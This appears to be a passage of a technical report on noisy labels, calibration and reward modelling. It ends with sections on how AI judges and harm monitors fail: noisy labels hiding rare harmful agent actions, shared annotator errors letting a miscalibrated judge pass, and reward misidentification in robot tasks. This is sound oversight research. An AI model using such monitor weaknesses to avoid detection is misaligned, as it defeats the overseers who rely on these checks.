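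The theorem takes the scores as given, and a single comparison can never satisfy its condition. Most prompts in the training data have only one pair of responses, so the authors instead fit one network that predicts q from features of the prompt. They say this network need not recover the annotators' actual noise. Their best method beat standard DPO in 68% of comparisons on 400 test prompts and 65% on 800, with another reward model as the judge. The method also corrects for response length, so these figures do not show how much the noise scale contributed.

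*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) goes further and lets each response have its own amount of noise. Comparisons alone then don't determine the unit of the reward scale, but adding two absolute thresholds does. Suppose raters' impressions of a response are normally distributed, and raters call it "acceptable" if their impression is above 0 and "good" if it is above 1. If 84% find the response acceptable and 50% find it good, the average impression is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If only 69% find it acceptable and still 50% find it good, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

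### When order is enough

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Squaring positive rewards, or applying any other increasing function, never changes which response is highest, so only the order matters. (Deciding whether a larger n is worth the computing cost does require the scale.)

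Most RLHF training works differently. It maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the language model before this stage of training. A policy here means the probabilities with which a model gives each response, and the penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

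(reference probability) × e^(reward / temperature).

The best policy now depends on the rewards through an exponential, so their spacing matters. The table shows this policy at a temperature of 1 for three responses that the reference policy gives equally often.

| Response | Reference policy | Rewards 0, 1, 2 | Rewards 0, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 33% | 9% | 2% |
| Middle | 33% | 24% | 5% |
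| Best | 33% | 67% | 94% |

Rewards of 0, 1 and 4 rank the responses in the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but they move the policy about three times as far from the reference, with a KL divergence of 0.82 instead of 0.27. Multiplying all the rewards by the same constant would be harmless, because developers tune the temperature anyway, and rewards of 0, 2 and 4 at a temperature of 2 give the same policy as 0, 1 and 2 at a temperature of 1. But changing the temperature cannot make rewards of 0, 1 and 2 equivalent to 0, 1 and 4, and a single temperature cannot correct a scale that differs from prompt to prompt.

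When two responses are equally common and the temperature is 1, the best policy chooses the better response with the same probability that the fitted model assigns to annotators choosing it. At a true reward gap of 3, this probability should be 95%, but randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowers it to 86%, so the policy chooses the worse response more often because of the annotators' misclicks.

Scale matters again when one choice has to serve many prompts. Suppose half of a system's prompts are about coding, where concise answers are better by 2 and the noise scale is 1. The other half are medical, where detailed answers are better by 3 and the noise scale is 3. A standard reward model fits each gap divided by its noise scale, which gives 2 for coding and 1 for medical prompts, so it still identifies the better style for each kind of prompt. But a developer who must pick one style for everything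 would choose concise answers, because the fitted rewards put them ahead by 0.5 on average, even though detailed answers are actually better by 0.5.

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that risky choices raise the same issue. Suppose one action has a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst, while another gives the middle outcome for certain. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the gamble is worth 0.8, so the certain outcome is better. With rewards of 0, 1 and 4, the gamble is worth 1.6 and becomes the better choice.

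Some training methods try to work without the reward scale. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) estimates only which of two behaviours has the higher reward in each comparison, then takes a majority vote to decide which way to change the policy. This works even when the curve is unknown, but the vote can favour a change that lowers the average reward. For example, if a change raises the reward by 1 in 60% of cases and lowers it by 3 in the other 40%, the majority favours it even though the average falls by 0.6.

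### A third of the labels flipped

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much usable reward noisy comparisons can provide. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses with it, and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In the noisy version, they drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6% of the labels differ from the noiseless ones.

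They then used the small models to select responses and recorded the highest true reward achieved. With M comparisons, the gain grew roughly as √(log M) for both clean and noisy labels. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99% of the variation with clean labels and 95% with noisy labels. A log M curve fitted the noisy-label results equally well.

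The theory behind the curve gives the same upper bound for clean and noisy labels. The proof that noisy labels can come close to this bound ranks each response by the share of comparisons it wins, so it uses only the order of the rewards. In the experiments, the trend also held for the exponential formula above, which does use the reward scale. But the noise followed the Bradley–Terry curve exactly, with the same scale for every prompt, so the small models were fitting the correct curve. The experiments show that many errors are tolerable when they depend on the reward gap in the assumed way. They don't show what happens when the noise varies by prompt or by pair.

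*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports a small test of its method at different noise levels. In a simple grid world, the method did as well at a noise temperature of 1.1 as at 1, but worse at 2.

### Accurate reward models, failing policies

So far, unlimited data has meant unlimited comparisons of every kind of response the policy might produce, but real comparisons cover only responses from earlier policies. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how much can go wrong outside that range. They trained reward models for three simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons each, labelled using a known true reward, then trained policies to maximise the learned rewards.

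| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly all the training examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of reducing its distance from the mouth. The two rules agree until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the trained robot kept moving the spoon past it, towards the back of the patient's head.

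The learned rewards scored these policies above the ones that did the task properly, so the training algorithm was not at fault. The error was in how the reward models ranked behaviour missing from the comparisons, not in the scale of the rewards. This error could not show up in test accuracy because the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. Adding noise to the labels made the problem worse, and in some cases higher validation accuracy went with a worse policy.

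Later results are consistent with this finding, though they don't repeat the experiment. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a language model's true reward first rose as training moved it further from the reference policy, then fell while training was still maximising the learned reward. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a third pass over the MultiPref data made a Bradley–Terry reward model less accurate on held-out MultiPref pairs but better on RewardBench 2. In their robot simulations, more accurate reward models generally did lead to better policies, although many of the differences were within the margin of error.

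## What extra data would recover calibrated confidence?

A hospital that has learned which patients probably have pneumonia may also want to know how probable pneumonia is. More single labels from the same annotators will not help. Expert-checked labels, repeated labels for the same patient, and outside knowledge of the flip rates can help, but some of these recover only an average.

### A calibrated score can be wrong for every group

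Suppose the hospital has two equally common groups of X-rays, both with a noisy posterior of 0.7. In the first group, every patient has pneumonia and the annotators miss 30% of cases. In the second, 70% of patients have pneumonia and every label is correct. A model that fits the recorded labels gives all these X-rays a score of 0.7.

If experts check a random sample of these patients, they find pneumonia in about 85% of them, so the hospital changes the score to 0.85. The new score is calibrated, because 85% of the patients who receive it have pneumonia. But the clean posterior is 1 in one group and 0.7 in the other. A doctor who treats patients with scores above 0.8 would treat both groups, although only the first has a clean posterior above 0.8.

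Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give a more extreme example in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. If two classes are equally common and perfectly separable, a model that outputs 0.5 for every input is calibrated. Its scores imply that the best possible classifier has an error rate of 50%, although the true rate is zero.

Under class-symmetric noise, recalibrating the noisy posterior still gives the right error rate for the Bayes classifier. Inputs with the same noisy posterior have true posteriors on the same side of one half, so the classifier assigns them the same class, and the recalibrated score gives its average error on them. In the hospital's case, a score of 0.85 implies a 15% error rate, which is the average of 0% and 30%.

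To recover the two posteriors, the hospital has to recalibrate each group separately. With 50 expert labels per group, it would find 50 cases in the first and about 35 in the second, which is enough to tell the posteriors apart. But it has to know what distinguishes the groups, such as which team labelled the images.

### Recalibrating on a small clean sample

Isotonic regression, the step of Isotron that fits a curve that never decreases, is the usual way to recalibrate without assuming a particular curve. The hospital fits this curve to expert labels for a random sample of inputs that the model did not see in training. In this made-up example, 500 expert labels fall into five score bands.

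| Model's score | Expert labels | Truly 1 | Recalibrated score | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 6 | 0.06 | ±0.05 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 35 | 0.35 | ±0.09 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 72 | 0.70 | ±0.06 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 68 | 0.70 | ±0.06 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 97 | 0.97 | ±0.03 |

The third and fourth bands are out of order, so isotonic regression merges them. Halving the margins would take four times as many expert labels.

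If the noise preserves the order of the clean posteriors, inputs with the same noisy posterior also have the same clean posterior, and recalibration recovers that clean posterior. Otherwise, recalibration recovers only the average clean posterior at each score, or a smoothed version if those averages ever fall as the score rises. We cannot tell from the noisy labels which case applies.

Ushio and colleagues prove a bound for the order-preserving case. With n correct labels, the estimated error rate of the Bayes classifier is, with high probability, within roughly a constant times n^(−1/3) of the true value. Halving this bound takes eight times as many labels. If the scores also contain random errors with standard deviation σ, the bound grows in proportion to σ.

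The inputs that experts label must be a random sample of those with the same score. If doctors tend to send ambiguous cases for review, 80% of the checked X-rays might come from the second group, and recalibration would give 0.76 instead of 0.85. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* includes a strategy that collects expert labels only near the estimated boundary. This helps with decisions but doesn't check the confidence scale away from the boundary.

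Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used isotonic regression to recalibrate a language-model judge, accounting for response length because judges tend to favour long answers. They compared five systems on 4,961 prompts, with GPT-5 in place of human experts. GPT-5 scores for 5% of prompts were enough to rank pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time. Confidence intervals based on raw judge scores missed the true average in all 50 repetitions, while intervals that allowed for recalibration error contained it about 95% of the time.

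They report a 14-fold cost saving. An expert score cost as much as 16 judge scores, so expert scores for all five systems would cost 80 units per prompt. Five judge scores and a 5% expert sample cost 5.8 units. The saving relies on using one expert sample for all five systems, and this failed for a deliberately unhelpful system. A fresh 5% sample for each system would reduce the saving to about 9-fold. Their check for such failures uses only a system's average score, so it would not detect that 0.85 is too low for one group and too high for another.

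Even fewer labels may be enough for a panel of judges. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined the votes of 104 judges on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses. The full panel reached an average log loss of 0.01 with 75 correct labels, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300. That loss looks too good, however, because each wrong decision adds at least 0.69 to the total, so at most 1.4% of decisions could be wrong. The panel was wrong on 6.4% before recalibration, and adjusting a single score rarely removes that many errors. Perhaps the data nearly always code the correct response in the same way, and recalibration could use that pattern to reduce the loss.

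### Two labels for the same patient

Repeated labels can reveal the flip rate without any expert labels. Suppose two annotators label the same patient, and their errors are class-symmetric and independent given the true label. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

A = (1 − f)² + f² = 1 − 2f(1 − f).

This separates the three worlds from the beginning of the report.

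| Clean posterior η | Flip rate f | Noisy posterior η̃ | Agreement A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.625 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

If the flip rate is below one half, solving for f and substituting it into the centred equation gives

η = 1/2 + (η̃ − 1/2) / √(2A − 1).

With η = 0.9 and f = 0.25, 1,000 pairs of noisy labels determine η to within about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. About 150 expert labels would give the same precision, so one expert label is worth about 13 noisy ones in this case.

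The hospital has to measure agreement separately wherever the flip rate differs. Agreement is 58% in the group with a clean posterior of 1 and 100% in the group with a clean posterior of 0.7. If the hospital pools the two groups, it sees 79% agreement, and the formula gives a clean posterior of 0.76 for both.

The annotators also need to know something about the patient that the model does not. Suppose they see only the X-ray, and each has a 70% chance of recording pneumonia for any image in the group. The labels then don't depend on the patient's true condition, and two annotators agree 58% of the time. The formula gives η = 1 even if only 70% of the patients are ill. In that case the noise is not class-symmetric, since the flip rate is 0.3 for ill patients and 0.7 for healthy ones. Collecting thirty labels per patient instead of two would not help, but a laboratory test would.

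### Why unequal flip rates require a third label

When the flip rates differ by class, there are three unknowns: η, ρ1 and ρ0. Pairs of labels give only two numbers, the share of 1s and the agreement rate. Suppose η is 0.2, and annotators recognise every pneumonia case but wrongly flag 62.5% of healthy patients. Then 70% of labels are 1s and 62.5% of pairs agree, exactly as when η is 0.9 and both flip rates are 0.25.

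A third label separates the two cases. The table shows how many of 1,000 patients would receive each number of pneumonia labels.

| Pneumonia labels out of three | η = 0.9, both flip rates 0.25 | η = 0.2, ρ1 = 0, ρ0 = 0.625 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 381 | 395 |
| 2 | 394 | 352 |
| 1 | 169 | 211 |
| 0 | 56 | 42 |

The general result rests on Kruskal's 1977 theorem about three-dimensional tables of numbers. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) explains that the probabilities of every combination of three labels form such a table. The theorem gives conditions under which only one set of class probabilities and error rates can produce it. With two classes, the conditions are that both classes occur among the patients and that no annotator's flip rates sum to exactly one. The class names could still be swapped, but the usual assumption that the flip rates sum to less than one rules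 this out. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Instant*, state that three such informative labels are necessary and sufficient when the noise depends on the input.

Kruskal's theorem requires the labels to be independent given the truth. Li, Xia and colleagues prove a related result in *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) for images with several labels, such as "fish" and "water". Labels for other objects then replace repeated labels for the same object. Two noisy labels are not enough to determine the flip rates for one object. Three are enough if the two labels for other objects are independent given the first object's true label, but not if they are dependent.

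Shared misconceptions break this independence. Suppose all 1,000 patients have pneumonia, but every annotator learned from the same textbook and misses the same unusual 30% of cases. The annotators always agree, so the formula gives a flip rate of 0 and a clean posterior of 0.7, when the true values are 0.3 and 1. Adding annotators with the same training would not change these estimates. Human annotators share some errors, as the confusions in CIFAR-10N show, so high agreement is weak evidence of accuracy unless the annotators' mistakes have different causes.

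### If the flip rates are known

When the flip rates are known at every input, the equation at the start of the report gives the clean posterior directly. The conformal corrections for known noise assume the same knowledge. Small errors in the rates can change the clean posterior substantially. For a noisy posterior of 0.7, class-symmetric rates of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 give clean posteriors of 0.83, 0.9 and 1.

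An average flip rate is not a safe substitute for each group's own rate. The hospital's two groups have flip rates of 0.3 and 0, which average 0.15. Using 0.15 for both gives a posterior of 0.79, which is wrong for each group and is not calibrated even for the two groups combined.

A sample with both expert and noisy labels can provide the noise rates, as in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*. If the rates are constant within each class, it is enough to count how often each noisy label appears among the examples that experts assigned to that class. The sample must be large enough to show how the rates vary with the input if they do.

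*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out how to divide expert labels between correct and wrong answers when measuring a fairly accurate judge. If a judge accepts 80% of all answers, rejects 2.5% of correct ones and accepts 10% of wrong ones, wrong answers should get about half as many expert labels as correct ones. This split gives the most precise estimate of a model's overall accuracy, but it does not show how confident to be in any single answer.

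### Annotators' stated confidence

Annotators can also say how sure they are. A doctor who writes "70% likely to be pneumonia" provides more information than one who ticks a box, but people use such numbers differently. Ushio and colleagues treat stated confidence as the clean posterior after an unknown distortion. If the distortion preserves order, isotonic regression with one correct label per case can undo it, even if the doctor says 70% when the true probability is 50%. The correct labels are needed because stated confidence alone does not determine the scale. The distortion does not preserve order if doctors are most confident about their misconceptions, or if the scores come from a mix of cautious and bold doctors.

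The share of annotators who choose a class can be distorted in the same way. Ushio and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10H images into animals and other objects. When they used the raw vote shares to estimate the lowest possible error rate, the estimate was higher than the 0.05% error rate of an existing model. The likely cause is that the CIFAR-10H annotators saw shrunken images, while the original labels came from image searches made before the shrinking. Recalibrating the vote shares with the original labels gave far more plausible estimates.

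The researchers also applied the method to 32,829 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. They used the average reviewer score as the stated confidence and the accept-or-reject decision as the correct label. But the decisions were partly based on the scores, so recalibration shows how well the scores predict the decisions and gives little evidence about whether the decisions were right.

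### Clean labels or more noisy ones?

If the goal is accuracy rather than calibrated confidence, more noisy labels can be worth buying. Whether clean labels are a better buy depends on the kind of labeling errors and the prices.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a model to choose among named options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message. They replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with either random wrong options or the option most easily confused with the right one.

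| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 points |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −4.6 points |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −12.3 points |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −24.3 points |
| 20%, easily confused | 79.4% | −7.2 points |

With 10% random errors, accuracy barely changed, but the model went from overconfident to underconfident. With 20% random errors, the full dataset was worth about 1,098 clean examples, so clean labels are the better buy if they cost less than about 2.6 times as much as noisy ones. With easily confused options, the full dataset was worth only about 455 clean examples, so clean labels are the better buy up to about 6.2 times the price.

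These ratios are rough, because each noisy result comes from a single training run and language models generated all the data. The researchers adjusted the model's confidence using about 280 held-back examples with the same share of wrong labels. Correcting only those labels might have removed much of the underconfidence, but the researchers did not test this.

Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, compared training on clean labels for a quarter of the images with training on flawed labels for all of them. The models outlined regions in satellite and aerial images and were scored on how well these overlapped the true regions. When the flawed labels outlined burn scars very coarsely, models trained on the clean quarter scored 14.4 points higher, but they scored lower when the errors were milder. On a land-cover dataset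 where the flawed labels left out many objects, the difference was too small to tell which approach was better.

*Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), a study of image labels from a crowd campaign, found that label quality and quantity both helped. Replacing 6,147 old labels with the same number of new ones raised accuracy by 3.4 points, and enlarging the set added another 4.1. Accuracy was 65.0% with only 1,405 new labels, compared with 62.7% with all the old ones. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found that, on crowdsourced news texts, methods that collected several labels per text tended to beat those that relied on the single best annotator.

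Which labels are best to buy also depends on the total budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found that weak labels costing one cent each were the best purchase at small budgets. At a budget of $4,097, it was better to buy only high-quality labels.

Even when noisy labels are free, using them to measure a model's accuracy can require more human labels than grading answers directly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives when a corrected language-model judge costs less than having people grade a random sample of answers. The correction requires human labels to measure the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time. For the same precision, measuring the two error rates separately then takes about 1.6 times as many human labels as direct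 grading. If people grade a random sample and use it to recalibrate the judge, as Landesberg and Narayan do, they need about 0.63 times as many labels as direct grading, because the sample also measures the model's accuracy directly.

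## Is a correct most-likely answer enough to oversee AI systems?

Companies often use one AI model to check another. A judge model grades answers or picks the better of two, and a monitor looks for harmful actions. Both usually depend on labels from people or weaker models, so the limits of noisy labels apply to them too. If the noise is class-symmetric with flip rates below one half, enough labels determine which verdict on each output is more likely to be right, but not how likely. Whether this is sufficient for oversight depends on how the overseer uses the verdicts.

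### What each oversight task needs

| Task | What the overseer needs | Can labels with class-symmetric noise supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two answers | Most likely answer | Yes |
| Accept or reject, when both mistakes cost the same | Most likely answer | Yes |
| Review the 100 outputs most likely to be harmful | Order | Only if the noise preserves it |
| Review the 100 outputs with the highest expected harm | Probabilities, up to a common factor | No |
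| Send a verdict to a person if its chance of being wrong is above 5% | The boundary at 5% | No, but the mistakes are cautious ones |
| State how many bad outputs get through | Average error rate among accepted outputs | Only an upper limit |

Knowing which outputs are more likely to cause harm is not enough to rank them by expected harm. One output might have a 2% chance of causing a harm of size 50, and another a 30% chance of causing a harm of size 5. The expected harms are 1 and 1.5, so reviewers should start with the second output. If label noise has a constant flip rate of 10%, the probabilities become 11.6% and 34%, which are still in the right order. But the expected harms now appear to be 5.8 and 1.7, so reviewers would start with the first output.

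Stating how many bad outputs get through is easier in one respect, because it requires only the average error rate among accepted outputs. Experts can estimate that rate by checking a random sample of those outputs, even if individual scores are badly calibrated.

### 0, 100 or 300 errors

Suppose a judge model cannot tell 1,000 answers apart, and each answer has one human label, where 1 means acceptable. The noisy posterior is 0.7, so the judge accepts them all. Acceptance is the most likely verdict in each of the three worlds from the opening X-ray example. But the average number of bad answers is 0 if the clean posterior is 1, 100 if it is 0.9, and 300 if it is 0.7.

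Suppose a person who reviews an answer always recognises a bad one. Each review carries a loss of 1, and each bad answer that gets through carries a loss of 5.

| Bad answers, on average | Cost of accepting all | Cost of reviewing all | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | Accept |
| 100 | 500 | 1,000 | Accept |
| 300 | 1,500 | 1,000 | Review |

An overseer who reads the judge's score of 0.7 as a probability expects 300 bad answers and reviews everything. That wastes 1,000 units if there are no bad answers and 500 if there are 100. Accepting everything wastes 500 if there are 300 bad answers. More labels of the same kind would not help the overseer choose, but 50 expert checks usually would, because they would find about 0, 5 or 15 bad answers if the total were 0, 100 or 300.

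### When the most likely answer is enough

Some systems have to give an answer, and either mistake would be equally bad. For example, a tutoring program that must show a student one of two solutions should show the one that is more likely to be better. That choice is the same whether the probability is 0.7 or 1.

Class-symmetric noise also allows some one-sided safety claims. If the noisy posterior of an accepted answer is 0.95, the clean posterior is at least 0.95, so 1,000 such answers contain at most 50 bad ones on average. This upper bound can be far too high. If annotators mislabel 20% of answers, no noisy posterior exceeds 0.8, so the labels alone can never support a claim of fewer than 200 bad answers per 1,000.

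An experiment with AI judges shows how large the downside of this caution can be. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had language models compare pairs of responses, and accepted a verdict only if the judge was confident enough. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, and averaged the probabilities. If a judge gives a response a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, the average is 70%, so a habit of favouring the first response no longer looks like confidence.

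They then used about 1,000 comparisons with human labels to find the loosest confidence cut-off that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts within a target, counting a verdict as wrong if it differs from the human label. For a target of 10%, each wrong accepted verdict adds 0.9 to a total, each right one subtracts 0.1, and the total must be −1 or below, so 100 accepted verdicts can include at most nine errors. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and new comparisons from the same source.

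To test the method's robustness, the researchers flipped some of the calibration labels at random and measured the results against unflipped labels. By the earlier relation between true and noisy error rates, flipping a fraction ε of the labels turns a true error rate e into an apparent one of

ε + (1 − 2ε)e.

Setting this equal to 10% gives the highest true error rate that should pass. The table compares this rate with the results for four judges on three benchmarks.

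| Calibration labels flipped | Highest true error that should pass | Measured true error | Verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.8–10.0% | 25–98% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 4.6–5.6% | 6–82% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.3–2.2% | 1–20% |
| 15% | None | 0–0.8% | 0–1.9% |
| 20% | None | 0–0.4% | 0–0.4% |

With 15% of labels flipped, even a perfect judge appears to be wrong 15% of the time, so the method should accept nothing. The few verdicts it did accept passed by chance. The judges were open models from 2024. The method would accept more verdicts from better judges when the labels are clean, but the limits in the second column apply to any judge.

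Badshah and colleagues call this the desirable way to fail, because the method abstains instead of letting errors through. But a judge that leaves more than 99% of its cases to humans is close to useless to an overseer with few reviewers. Knowing the flip rate would solve the problem in principle. If 20% of labels are flipped, a true error rate of 10% is measured as 26%, so the overseer could raise the target for measured error to 26%.

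### Rare harms and safety claims

The most likely answer is least useful when harm is rare and severe. A coding agent might take 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 look suspicious and each have a 5% chance of being harmful, while the other 99,000 each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. About 60 actions would be harmful, but the most likely answer for every action is "harmless". A monitor that gives this answer would never raise an alarm, just as the clinic's rule with the lowest error rate scanned nobody.

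Ranking the actions is much more useful here. With time for 1,000 reviews, people can read the suspicious actions and find about 50 of the 60 harmful ones. This still works with a constant flip rate, because the suspicious actions stay at the top of the list.

Label noise ruins the estimate of how much harm occurs. If annotators mislabel 2% of actions in both directions, they record about 2,060 harmful actions instead of 60. That count is correct as an upper limit, but it is 34 times the true number. If they instead miss half of the harmful actions and raise no false alarms, they record 30. The noise in this second case is not class-symmetric, and its error is dangerous because a safety claim based on these labels would understate the rate of harm by half.

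Checking a claim about a rare harm directly takes many expert labels. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 accepted actions are harmful, experts have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen ones and find none harmful. If the experts miss half of the harmful actions, they have to check about 6,000.

### Can overseers trust an AI judge's confidence?

Results so far are discouraging for overseers who hope to avoid these costs by relying on the confidence that a judge already reports. Badshah and colleagues accepted every verdict to which the judge gave a probability above 90%. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human comparisons, between 18% and 25% of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

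A more accurate judge can have less useful confidence. The same researchers ran a small judge five times on each MT-Bench comparison and took a majority vote. The vote was right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for their two-order method. But when they used the size of the majority as the confidence score, a randomly chosen correct verdict scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only 41% of the time, counting ties as half. For the two-order method, the figure was 69%. The vote is therefore better for an overseer who needs a single answer, and the two-order method is better for deciding which verdicts to double-check.

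How an overseer combines several judges' votes also matters. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li combined the votes of 38 judges in two ways on JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs with objectively correct answers. One method uses the share of judges who vote for a response as the confidence in that response. The other weights each judge by its past accuracy and multiplies the evidence as if the judges erred independently.

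| Method | Accuracy | Pairs with confidence of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 70% | 15% |
| Weighted, assuming independence | 74% | 87% |

The two methods are almost equally accurate. But if people review every pair with confidence below 90%, they review 85% of the pairs under the first method and 13% under the second. The second method requires less review because it is overconfident. Among pairs with confidence of at least 90%, it gets 22% wrong.

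The assumption that judges err independently probably explains much of this. When five judges that are each right 70% of the time all agree, their verdict has a nearly 99% chance of being right if they err independently, but only a 70% chance if they are copies of one another. Many of the judges in the panel come from the same few model families.

Keeping only the five most accurate judges raised accuracy from 74% to 79%. Li argues that an overseer who wants calibrated probabilities should still keep the whole panel and recalibrate it, because a weak judge's disagreement can indicate a difficult case. The mathematical argument is sound, since an ideal forecaster never does worse with additional votes. The experimental evidence is weaker because it relies on the implausibly low losses after recalibration.

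Judges that rate responses instead of choosing between them have similar problems. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, asked four language models to rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 5, and used human ratings to build conformal prediction sets with a 90% target. The sets met the target, but on average they contained about 4.9 of the 5 possible ratings for fluency and factual consistency, and about 3 for relevance.

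They suggest sending a summary to a person when its set covers the whole scale. Set width correlated with error at 0.58 across all judges and criteria, but within single criteria the correlation ranged from 0.34 down to about zero. This is partly because each set contains every rating within a fixed distance of the judge's rating, so its width changes only when the end of the scale cuts it off. With a distance of 2, a rating of 3 gives all five values, a rating of 4 gives four, and a rating of 5 gives three. So the rule would send people the summaries with middling ratings, whether or not they were hard for the judge to rate.

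More complex methods can adapt the interval's width to each case, but they need enough data. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine of them. On four reasoning tasks with about 200 examples each, one method's intervals contained the human rating 69–79% of the time, despite a 90% target. Another reached 95–97%, but its intervals averaged 3.0 to 3.8 points wide on a scale that spans 4 points. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combined the intervals of three judges and found the same trade-off, with the narrower intervals often missing the target.

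Averages can also hide failures on particular inputs. Gupta and Kumar had the judges compare eight summaries of each article in pairs, and looked for cycles in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. When the judges compared coherence, only 0.8–4.1% of triples formed such cycles. Yet between a third and a half of the articles had at least one, and for one article a judge produced cycles in 30% of the triples. If the summaries have a true order, every cycle contains at least one wrong verdict. An overseer can find these inconsistencies without human labels, but a judge can also be wrong without producing cycles.

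### Random errors are the mild case

The errors that Badshah and colleagues injected were unrelated to the content of the responses, so they could only make the judge look worse. Real annotators and AI judges can make the same mistakes, such as preferring a longer answer to a better one, and these shared mistakes make the judge look better.

Suppose a judge is highly confident in 1,000 verdicts, of which 150 are wrong. The annotators who label the calibration data make the same mistake as the judge in 80 of those 150 cases and make no other mistakes, so the judge appears to be wrong in 70 verdicts, or 7% of them. With a target error rate of 10%, the method accepts all 1,000 verdicts, although the true error rate is 15%. If the same number of label errors had fallen at random, the judge would have appeared to be wrong about 21% of the time, and the method would have rejected this cut-off.

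Changing the task can break the guarantee even when the labels are correct. Badshah and colleagues chose cut-offs on RewardBench, where their judges did well, and applied them to two harder benchmarks. The error rate among accepted verdicts rose to 15–20%. Cut-offs from the harder benchmarks were safe on RewardBench, with error rates of 4–7%, but accepted fewer verdicts than they safely could have. The method also accepts few verdicts from inaccurate judges. On JudgeBench, it accepted only 2% and 11% of the verdicts from two judges that were right about 60% of the time.

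The same two dangers arise when a stronger model is trained on a weak supervisor's labels. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes learning when to trust the supervisor, cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise the stronger model's training when the new data differ from the old.

### The confidence of models that learn from weak supervisors

A student that copies its supervisor's probabilities exactly also copies its calibration error. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, state a more general result. With two classes, they put the difference between the two models' calibration errors at no more than

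√(1 − e^(−d)),

where d is the average KL divergence between the supervisor's probabilities and the student's. With d = 0.01, for example, the difference could be at most 10 percentage points.

This bound cannot hold in general. A supervisor that gives every answer a score of 0.5 is calibrated if half of the answers are acceptable. Suppose its student gives the acceptable answers 0.501 and the others 0.499. The bound limits the student's calibration error to about 0.1 percentage points, but the actual error is almost 50. The student also makes every yes-or-no decision correctly, which its supervisor cannot do.

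The paper's experiments are informative even without the theorem. The researchers trained small language models on 4,000 pairs of responses to learn which was less harmful, used them to label another 4,000 pairs, and trained larger student models on those labels. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated. Training the students for longer brought their calibration errors down towards the 4 to 5 percentage points of the smallest supervisors, but it also lowered their accuracy. The largest GPT-2 model ended up less accurate than the smallest one, which had supervised it. The students became better calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated supervisor, but they got worse at picking the most likely answer. The supervisors had learned from the dataset's own labels, so the low calibration errors do not show what happens when those labels are systematically wrong.

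Training with rewards can damage confidence in a different way. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured a language model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and grouping answers with the same meaning. If 70% of the responses name Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions, including with reinforcement learning, were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

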